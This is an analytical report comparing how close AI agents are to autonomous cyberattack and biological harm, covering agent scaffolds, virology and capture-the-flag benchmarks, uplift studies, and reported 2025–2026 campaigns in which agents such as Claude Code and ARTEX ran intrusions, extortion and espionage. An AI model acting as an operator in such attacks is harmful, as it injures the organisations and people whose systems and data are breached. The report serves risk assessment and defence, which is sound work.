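# How far AI agents are from autonomous cyber and biological threats

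## What an AI agent is and what an autonomous threat would require

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model takes actions to pursue a goal. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text. Such a model can only produce answers by itself, but the agent's software also lets it edit files, run programs and use websites, and it can continue for many steps without human input.

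This ability to act matters for two kinds of harm, cyberattacks and the deliberate use of disease. In early 2025, several AI safety researchers and one leading laboratory judged that language models already matched expert virologists in knowledge, but that serious cyberattacks were further off because they required systems that could act over many steps. Testing that judgement requires some understanding of what acting over many steps involves and how much of it each kind of attack needs.

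### How a model becomes an agent

Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold, or harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This loop repeats until the model replies with a final answer instead of a tool request.

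Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a small repair in the documentation for its coding agent. A user asks Claude to fix one file's failing tests, which are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. Claude first requests a run of the tests, and three fail. It then asks to read the faulty file and the test file. On the third turn it edits the code and has the tests run again, and all three pass. On the fourth it tells the user that the job is done. The user's request did not reveal where the fault lay. Claude got that information from the first two turns, and the second test run showed whether the edit had worked.

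In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang divide programs that chain model calls into workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand, and agents, in which the model directs its own steps and use of tools. Agreement on a definition came slowly. Willison (2025), a software developer who had once gathered 211 definitions from the public, settled on a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*.

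The loop is simple but hard to keep going for a long time, partly because of limited memory. The scaffold has to send the model the history of the job at every step, and a model can take in only so much text at once, a limit called the context window. Bolin notes that hundreds of tool requests can exhaust it. Scaffolds therefore replace older history with a summary, which Anthropic warns may leave out specific instructions from early in the job.

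Errors also accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and no step can be repeated, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a hundred-step task succeeds about 37% of the time; at 99.9%, about 90%. Real agents depart from this formula because the loop lets them see a failure and try again, so recovering from mistakes may matter as much as avoiding them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 30 countries advised on, lists the ways in which agents had failed in long attack sequences: they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. The list describes systems as of February 2026, but it is still a fair description of what "unable to act over many steps" means in practice.

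### Agency as a matter of degree

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree and do not set a cutoff for what counts as an agent. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness means that the system behaves as if built to achieve a measurable objective, and long-term planning means that its decisions depend on one another over time.

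Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A person using a search engine has to type the queries, open the papers, follow the references and write the notes, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. They also distinguish agency from autonomy in the everyday sense of running unattended. Many factory robots run unattended for long periods, but they repeat a narrow routine whose effects stay within the factory, so on this account they are autonomous but lack agency.

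*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Its six levels of autonomy, adapted from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, range from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or body it works for) dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight. Goal complexity rises from a single goal with a direct path to many subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order. Generality is the range of tasks and domains the system can handle.

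Efficacy, the power to change things, is the dimension that matters most for comparing cyber and biological threats. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it by how much an agent can alter its environment and what kind of environment that is. A simulated environment has firm boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, it handles tangible things directly. An agent with constrained powers in a physical environment receives the same grade as one with intermediate powers in a mediated environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these grades as rules of thumb, and a live computer network does not fit neatly into any of the three categories, because it is not simulated, needs no human intermediary and contains no tangible objects for the agent to handle.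 It seems closest to the physical category in its consequences, since a hospital cannot simply reset its records after an attack.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. A statement that a model is or is not agentic is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold the model runs in.

### Four levels of involvement

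Profiles with four dimensions are too unwieldy for following a single question through several years of evidence, so this report uses its own coarser scale. The scale, shown below, grades how much of an operation an AI system carries out, using software repair as the example.

| Level | What the system does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Answers questions | Everything else | Explains what an error message probably means |
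| Assistant | Does single steps | Choose the steps and join them together | Writes one corrected piece of code |
| Operator | Runs whole stages under direction | Set each stage and judge the outcome | Finds a fault, repairs it, tests the repair and waits |
| End-to-end agent | Works from a goal alone | Choose the goal | Keeps a website running, from spotting faults to releasing repairs |

The levels describe how a model is used in a particular setting, so the same model may be an adviser in one setting and an operator in another. Anthropic's repair example is at the operator level because a person chose the job and would decide what came next.

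Other published scales use some of the same words differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the role of the human user. At the lowest level of machine autonomy, the user is an "operator" who directs all of the agent's actions. At the highest, the user is an "observer" who can watch the agent and press an emergency switch. In this report, "operator" always means the AI system.

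### What each kind of attack involves

Bengio and colleagues describe a typical cyberattack as a chain of stages in which attackers identify targets, look for weaknesses, develop and use the means to exploit one, and then keep their access until they have achieved their objective, such as stealing data or destroying systems. These stages are mostly digital, but some targets have no outside connection, and an agent running a long campaign alone would also need servers, money and a way to escape notice. Most of the work consists of issuing commands and reading the results, which is also how the agent loop works. A failed command often takes only seconds, and its output may show why it failed.

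Broadly, a biological operation begins with digital stages, which are learning and planning and may include design work on a computer. Someone then has to obtain materials and equipment, carry out laboratory work, check the product and deliver it. An AI system can advise on these later stages, and software can handle some of the paperwork, but the stages themselves are physical and usually need a person to carry them out. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, the environment is mediated. Feedback is also slower, because living material takes time to grow, and the model depends on the person in the laboratory to observe and report the results accurately.

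Bengio and colleagues cite some experts who think that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. But they also report that AI agents can now operate some laboratory equipment, so agents can do some of the physical work themselves, though they still need a stocked laboratory.

The 2025 judgement therefore compared two different levels. Matching virologists on written questions is an adviser-level achievement, while the cyberattack that seemed further off required at least an operator and, in its strongest form, an end-to-end agent. A model could plausibly reach the first level well before the second without biological attack being any closer than cyberattack, because an adviser in biology leaves most of the physical work undone. But an adviser may be all that a capable person lacks, in which case the low level is little reassurance.

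### Two meanings of "autonomous"

An autonomous attack can mean that a person gives an AI system a harmful goal and the system carries out the attack, or that a system starts doing harm without being asked. Bengio and colleagues classify the first risk as malicious use and the second as malfunction. The most serious malfunction in their review is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible.

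Bengio and colleagues list three requirements for loss of control. The system must have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. If a malicious person sets the goal instead, that person supplies the intent and can arrange the access, so the remaining requirements are capability and a way past any safeguards that would make the model refuse.

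An agent can act "on its own initiative" without having anything like a wish, because training can give it a goal that nobody intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

In a middle case, a user sets a legitimate goal and the agent pursues it by harmful means. Ordinary persistence can lead to this. Anthropic notes that when its scaffold denies Claude a tool, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying another approach makes an agent useful, but it becomes dangerous if that approach involves using someone else's computer without permission.

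This reference mainly concerns the first meaning, a system that acts for a person with a harmful goal. The second meaning, a system that acts harmfully without being asked, matters here mainly as evidence of capability, since a system that can break into a network unprompted could presumably do so on request. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility for its harms away from humans.

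### How researchers measure the danger

Nobody can ethically test these abilities by staging real attacks, so researchers rely on substitutes, each of which captures a part of the chain.

The smallest test of cyber skill is the capture-the-flag challenge, a security puzzle that the player solves by finding and using a planted weakness. For example, the player might have to retrieve a line of text hidden behind a deliberate flaw in a practice website. A cyber range is a larger test that uses a simulated computer network, where an agent can safely attempt a multi-step attack. The agent might start on one ordinary machine in an imaginary company and have to reach a protected file several machines away. A range tests whether an agent can join steps together, in addition to the single-step skill that a puzzle can show.

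A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This puts many kinds of task on one scale. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so the model's 80% horizon is shorter. Forecasters track the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. With a doubling time of *d* months, a horizon of *H* grows to *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months, so a two-hour horizon that doubled every six months would reach eight hours in a year. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest using typical human effort to gauge the complexity of a goal.

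Biological risk depends more on what people can do with a model's help. The central measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. In a simple study, two groups of novices attempt the same harmless laboratory procedure, one of them with an AI system, and researchers compare their success rates. How they report the difference matters, because a rise from 5% to 10% is both a doubling and a gain of five percentage points. Bengio and colleagues explain that law and international treaties restrict uplift studies, so researchers often use harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones.

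Uplift studies in which people do laboratory work can capture tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Written tests capture it only partly. For example, an experienced technician may see at a glance that a cell culture is going wrong but be unable to explain exactly how they can tell.

Developers turn measurements like these into decisions by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, designates a model "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and then applies additional protections. A model crosses a threshold when its developer finds that it has that level of ability, or can no longer rule it out, even if no one has used the model to cause harm.

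## The 2025 view that expert virology came first and cyberattack would follow

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. In a March 2025 podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he suggested that asking when AI will gain a particular risky capability is often more useful than asking when it will match humans in general. His examples were expert-level virology and carrying out cyberattacks, which he said "come at different times", though he did not say which would come first.

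The order is clearer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks had just published with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It says that some AI systems without safeguards "already exceed expert-level performance on numerous virology benchmarks". It describes attacks on power grids and water systems as something AI "could" do, and adds that only highly skilled operatives or states can presently mount them. In April, Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) that they expected AI to reach expert-level competence in cyber "soon", and they urged companies to start on safeguards before it did.

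Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, arrived at a similar ranking. Its *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), published on 19 March, reported that models were approaching or exceeding undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity and had expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology. But Anthropic thought the models did not yet pose a substantially elevated risk to national security in either field. Hendrycks and Hiscott, by contrast, thought publicly available models had already raised biological risk by orders of magnitude.

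### The argument behind the order

Neither Hendrycks nor Anthropic sets out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Models know as much as expert virologists about practical laboratory problems. Hendrycks and Anthropic both state this, Anthropic for troubleshooting questions in particular.
2. A person can do the physical work, so a model that only gives advice can already add to biological risk. Hendrycks and Hiscott state this.
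3. A major cyberattack requires a long chain of actions in a live network, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Anthropic comes close to stating this when it explains why it tests models on simulated networks as well as on puzzles.
4. Models in early 2025 could not carry out such a chain by themselves. Anthropic reports this as a test result.
5. Serious AI cyberattack would therefore arrive later than dangerous AI help with biology. This conclusion is a reconstruction, since nobody quoted here puts it in those words.

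Steps 3 and 4 are partly a reconstruction of Hendrycks's argument too. Hendrycks and colleagues stress a shortage of human expertise as the obstacle to infrastructure attacks, one that AI might remove. They do call recent demonstrations "impotent", including ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to cause harm. In the interview with Frazier, Hendrycks also spoke of capable agents as still to come, and thought 2025 might bring "some big AI agent advance". Both remarks fit step 4, but he never offers them as a reason cyber would come second.

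There is also a gap between steps 2 and 3. A person can carry out a model's instructions in a cyberattack as well as in biology, so it isn't obvious why advice should be enough in one field and not the other. The best answer is probably that typing the commands is trivial. The hard part of breaking into a network is deciding what to do after each result, and an unskilled typist can't help a model that loses track while making those decisions. In biology, some of the difficulty is manual and some is diagnostic, so a model could be good at diagnosis and leave the bench work to someone else.

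Hendrycks and colleagues also point to a difference in consequences, since a biological agent replicates itself and a small release could grow into a worldwide disaster. Even unreliable help from AI is therefore a concern, because an attacker might need to succeed only once.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Step 1 relies heavily on one test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions "numerous" benchmarks but cites only VCT there, and Anthropic also used VCT. The Center for AI Safety helped develop the test with SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention group, so Hendrycks was relying partly on his own organisation's work.

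*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio built the test to measure tacit knowledge, which ordinary exam questions tend to miss. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (just under six years on average) and asked them for problems from their own work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. A harmless example might show a photograph of a failed cell culture and ask which handling mistakes would explain it.

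The virologists submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each one, with neither side knowing who the other was. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web searches, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio counts 68 contributing experts, while the figure in the AI Frontiers article is 57. The test covers virology methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses. It leaves out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

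SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to the specialities they had named, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Those percentages come from different sets of questions, so it is fairer to compare o3 with each expert on that expert's own questions, where o3 did better than 94% of the experts. The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the result.

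Scores have kept rising. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks the test, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 52.0% and became the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outperform every expert who had taken the test.

| Who took the test | VCT score | Share of experts outperformed | Reported by |
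|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% (average) | – | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | about 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | about 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 48% | not listed | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% | SecureBio |

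The best score in the table rose by only about eight percentage points in the year after o3. Errors in the answer key may partly explain this, because SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it is no longer clear that the key is always right. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models have come close to perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, but not on VCT.

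An average of 22.1% looks strangely low for specialists answering questions in their own field. Each correct answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. SecureBio's explanation for the models' success is that their training text contains the views of many specialists, so a model can supply something like the wisdom of the crowd, which a virologist with a failed experiment would normally get by asking several colleagues.

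"Expert-level" therefore means the level of one specialist working alone, which is lower than the phrase suggests. It also doesn't mean reliable, since o3 got more than half the questions wrong.

The other tests that AI Frontiers cites show slightly weaker results for the models. On ProtocolQA, which covers common laboratory protocols, o3 scored 78% against an expert average of 79%. On the harder BioLP-bench, another OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored 34% against the experts' 38%. Models were far ahead only on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of theory, where o1 scored about 87% and experts 60%. These results support the claim that models had roughly matched experts on written questions by April 2025, but the stronger claim that they had overtaken experts in practical virology depends on VCT.

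### Anthropic's findings in cyber and biology

The cyber half of Anthropic's report starts with Claude's results on capture-the-flag challenges. On a public set written for high-school competitions, Claude went from solving less than a quarter of the challenges to nearly all of them in under a year. Anthropic also wrote new challenges to make sure that Claude had not simply seen the answers during training. On Cybench, another public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, up from about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. Anthropic summarized this as a rise from high-school to undergraduate level.

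Allowing five attempts is generous, because a failed attempt at a puzzle has no consequences, while one on a defended network may alert someone. Claude also still lagged behind human experts, particularly at finding hidden flaws in compiled programs and moving through a network.

Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested models' network skills on cyber ranges of about 50 machines. No model succeeded unaided. The researchers then gave the models simple instructions and software tools that cybersecurity specialists had built for the purpose. With these, Claude and several other models carried out an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

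This second result makes "further off" look doubtful. The scaffold made the difference between failure and success, so people outside the AI companies could already supply much of the missing ability to act. Specialists still had to build the tools, and the network was a simulation with no consequences for getting caught. But Anthropic expected models to need even this help less, because models that were better at extended reasoning would do more of the planning themselves.

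Within a year, Claude went from below the expert baseline on the VCT to comfortably above it. Anthropic's other biology results were more mixed. On a set of laboratory questions, the newest model beat human experts at planning cloning work, came close to them on protocols and on DNA and protein sequences, and did worse at reading scientific figures.

The company then ran small studies in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The groups with Claude seemed to do better, but even their best plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. Outside biodefence experts disagreed, with some noting that the model's knowledge had improved and others finding too many critical failures for an attack to succeed. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a malicious novice through the key practical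 steps, though it believed they were getting closer to the threshold for stronger safeguards.

A model can beat most virologists at troubleshooting and still help produce a plan that fails, because VCT tests one problem at a time, while errors accumulate over the many steps of a plan. Much the same weakness stopped the models on the simulated network, but it was harder to see in biology because the most prominent test did not measure it.

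### People with the skill, intent and severity

Hendrycks and Hiscott explain their alarm with a simple model of risk. In AI Frontiers they name three factors, which are the number of people with access to the skills for making a biological weapon, their intent to make one, and the severity of the harm it could do. They give no formula, but the reasoning amounts to a product:

expected harm per year = *N* × *p* × *S*

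Here *N* is the number of people with the skill, *p* is each person's yearly chance of using it for an attack, and *S* is the average harm per attack. Hendrycks and Hiscott estimate that top programmes have produced only a few hundred virologists, none of whom has been inclined to start a pandemic. If language models give the same skill to hundreds of millions of people, *N* grows by a factor of about a million, and the risk grows with it unless *p* or *S* falls.

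Of the factors in the formula, the article concentrates on access, because companies can decide who gets expert help, while nobody can do much about the intent of strangers. To add what they call friction, Hendrycks and Hiscott want models to refuse detailed instructions on dangerous pathogens by default, with a vetting process that lets legitimate researchers through. They also want screening at cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. They consider severity too, because models that improve beyond expert level might help someone design a deadlier virus.

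The weak point is the assumption that anyone with access to a model has the skill. It would be more accurate to add a fourth factor, *q*, for the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that a novice with a model succeeds one ten-thousandth as often as a trained virologist. A millionfold rise in *N* would still increase the risk a hundredfold. But if the work includes even one step that no amount of written advice can get a novice through, *q* is close to zero for nearly all of those extra people, and the rise in *N* adds little risk. The critical mistakes that Anthropic's novices made suggest that *q* was low in March 2025, but they don't show how low.

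Intent could push the estimate either way. People who spend years qualifying as virologists may be less inclined to cause harm than the general public. But Hendrycks and colleagues recall Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995 despite limited expertise. A group like that already has the intent, and better technical advice might be what it lacks. For such groups, the relevant comparison is between their chances of success with and without a model, and the total number of chatbot users is of very little use in making it.

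Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that expert-level agents would make matters worse because they could perform steps for a malicious user, whereas a chatbot gives instructions that the user has to interpret and carry out. In the terms used above, this would raise *q* for the least skilled users, because fewer steps would depend on them. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore want to keep such agents away from unvetted people. They accept that no freely available model could yet create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise, but they think a less capable model can still add to the risk.

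### Knowing and doing

The main objection to the 2025 ordering is that its evidence tested models as advisers in biology, with written questions, but as operators in cyber, with tasks they had to carry out. Passing the first kind of test and failing the second doesn't show that models were further ahead in biology. Sorting the evidence from spring 2025 by field and type of test shows this mismatch.

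| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowing** (answering questions) | o3 outperforms 94% of virologists on questions in their specialities | No comparison with human experts on written questions |
| **Doing** (carrying out the task) | No test of success at the bench; plans that novices wrote with Claude contain critical mistakes | About a third of Cybench solved; no unaided success on a network of about 50 machines, but success with added tools |

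The ordering compares written virology questions, in the top left cell, with practical cyberattacks, in the bottom right. A like-for-like comparison would stay within one row, and neither row supports the ordering. The top row has no cyber entry because neither Hendrycks nor Anthropic reported how models compared with security specialists on written questions. Models had been trained on a great deal of text about computer security, so they might have done very well. In the bottom row, cyber looks further along. An agent had completed a multi-step attack on a simulated network, with help, and nobody had reported anything comparable in a laboratory. SecureBio said at the time that studies of whether AI help improves results in real laboratories were still to come, and researchers later tested this in a randomised trial.

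Capture-the-flag challenges require a model to act, but on a small problem with a known solution, so they are closer to a practical exam than to an attack. VCT's troubleshooting questions are closer to practice than questions about theory are. Both points slightly blur the distinction between knowledge and action, but the comparison still fails because a model that answers a VCT question does no laboratory work.

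One can reply on Hendrycks's behalf that the two rows don't matter equally in the two fields, because knowledge is worth more where a human can do the rest. SecureBio answers a version of the objection along these lines. It accepts to some degree that only someone with expertise could ask such detailed troubleshooting questions, but says that manuals, tutorials and the same patient AI models can bring a less experienced person to the point where they get stuck. VCT covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. A model that gets people past those problems could matter a lot, even if it does no lab work itself.

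This reply works best for people who have some laboratory training but have never specialised in virology. They have the manual skills but lack the particular experience that VCT measures. It works much less well for complete novices, who lack both. The risk model should therefore probably use the number of people with general laboratory skills, which is far larger than a few hundred and far smaller than hundreds of millions. Even for this group, the benefit was still a prediction in 2025. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had worked on the test whether such a model would make them more productive, almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model in their work.

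The reply also changes what the 2025 judgement claims. If knowledge matters more in biology because people can do the rest, the judgement is about when AI advice becomes dangerous in the hands of a capable person, and biology plausibly came first in that sense. The judgement, read this way, gives no reason to think that AI systems would learn to act in biology before they learned to act on computer networks. The bottom row of the table suggests the opposite, and by March 2025 a set of added tools was already enough to close the remaining gap in cyber in simulation.

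## The view that autonomous cyberattack has already arrived

In March 2025, AI agents needed tools built by specialists to complete an attack on a simulated network. Twenty months later, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* reported that criminals were using AI systems to find software flaws and build attacks on them without human involvement.

Some people who investigate break-ins professionally hold this view. Snorre Fagerland, of the security company NorForge, has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades and used to assume that hacking agents would need at least some supervision. In October 2026, after watching some of them work, he told Reuters that the technology had obviously moved past that. The Business Times published the full Reuters report as *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*.

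People who hold this view argue that agents have overcome the limitation behind the 2025 judgement, which put serious cyberattack further off because models could not keep a long chain of actions going. Agents have since done so for hours against real companies, and have found ways around dead ends. A person still picks the victims and profits from the result, but the same is true when someone hires human hackers, who are still considered capable of attacking. They also argue that the agents don't have to be reliable, because an attempt costs a few dollars and the attacker can move on when one fails.

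Whether the record bears this out depends on how much of each attack the AI system carried out, and on how anyone knows.

### Attacks under human direction, August 2025 to September 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic described a hacker who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to research, break into and extort at least 17 organisations, including a defence contractor and several healthcare providers. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000, according to Fox News' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in cybercrime spree*. Claude scanned for weak points, wrote malicious software, sorted the stolen files and drafted the ransom notes. It acted as an operator because it carried out whole stages of the attack, but a person directed it throughout.

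The next case involved less human direction. In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign that the company had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into some of them. Anthropic said the attackers had used AI "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyber attacks themselves", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude executed 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

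That percentage is easy to misread because it measures Claude's share of the work without weighting tasks by importance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, people reportedly kept the strategic decisions, such as which organisations to attack and whether to remove their data. Each of these decisions may take only a minute but still determine the whole operation. Claude was again an operator, but this time people stepped in at only a few points.

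The evidence comes from Anthropic's own investigation. The company could see how the attackers used its model, though presumably not everything that happened inside the victims' networks. The US Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers question whether the campaign was as autonomous or as successful as Anthropic reported.

The levels did not rise steadily from there. In May 2026, Google announced that criminals had used AI to develop a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in this case one that the software's maker did not know about. This was the first confirmed case of its kind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Developing the exploit was impressive, but it was a single step, so it reached only the assistant level. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale themselves,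 and their own errors probably got in the way.

By September, agents were running much more of the process. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, described an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and run a group of AI agents there. The attacker used a chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from other parties, all in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems without manual intervention.

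Even so, Google said in the same report that it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* quotes both findings. Google's standard for full autonomy was evidently strict, since a campaign could run for hours without manual intervention and still not meet it.

The security company GreyNoise reported another operation that month, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against print-management servers. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, the attacker went from an empty workspace to a first successful break-in in just under four hours, and eventually compromised at least 440 servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Once the wider campaign began, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds.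 That speed is little evidence of agency, because ordinary software can also repeat a finished attack very quickly. The four hours of developing and testing are better evidence of what the agents contributed.

### One hacker and over 1,200 websites

The case that impressed Fagerland comes closest to an end-to-end agent. In early October he searched the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source program for coordinating AI agents. He found about two dozen that hackers were using and had accidentally left open to view, so he could follow what the agents did.

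The most active user, a Chinese speaker, had started on 25 September. The hacker aimed the agents at online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan and outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100 companies, typically after around 23 hours of probing. Fagerland estimated that the model use cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that the cost is unconfirmed and that it is hard to tell which models the hacker used.

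At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they looked for other systems connected with the company. They found a control panel and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had taken control of the server behind it. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that agents had difficulty recovering from errors. Agents that can abandon one line of attack and find another have overcome at least part of that difficulty.

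The low success rate also matters less than it seems to. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*

About one attempt in twelve succeeded here, so *s* is roughly 8%. Each attempt costs about $4, and an attacker who tries 50 such sites has a better than 98% chance of getting into at least one. Errors still accumulate within each attempt, but an attacker who doesn't mind which shop they break into can succeed even if most attempts fail. An attacker who wants one particular company has only about an 8% chance, or less if the company is better defended than the average site on the list.

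The evidence is better than in most of the other cases, because Fagerland watched the agents during the campaign and Reuters independently reviewed the activity to identify victims. The appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed a break-in at a standalone site that held only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins. But most of the listed victims did not respond, so the total rests largely on the agents' own records.

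Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took. According to TechRadar, Fagerland thought the aim was to gain lasting access to shopping and payment systems in order to steal money later. The agents handled the break-ins from a short description of the goal. That counts as end-to-end work if the whole task was to break in, but the operation was unfinished as a theft.

### The FBI alert of 13 November 2026

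The FBI's evidence suggests that many attackers now work this way. Its alert concerned ARTEX, another open-source program that coordinates AI agents. The program's developer had released it in July for authorised security testing. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* explains that a user states an objective in plain language, and the agents turn it into commands and run them with minimal human input. The FBI said that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. It said some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access, normally reserved for administrators, in under three hours.

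The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. If that is right, it answers one doubt about the earlier cases, that skilled hackers may have supplied much of the ability themselves. South Korean police detained seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. The arrests so far are only weak support for the FBI's claim, because a group of seven may well include a skilled hacker.

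Press reports of the alert sometimes confuse attempts with successes. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customer environments by compromising a backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* gives this as the number of environments the attackers tried to sign in to. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. In a separate espionage campaign, the attackers used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. In both cases, fewer than a tenth of the targets are confirmed to have been compromised, though the true numbers may be higher.

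Those numbers still represent real harm, and attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. But the alert was written to warn potential victims, and it doesn't separate what the agents did in each intrusion from what their user did. A few intrusions may have needed nothing from the user beyond the initial objective, but the published evidence doesn't show which, so Operator is the safest classification.

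Amazon set up decoy systems that captured the activity of agents it believed, with moderate confidence, to be running on ARTEX. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon could not verify what those agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Any count that relies on agents' records, including the one in Fagerland's case, has this weakness.

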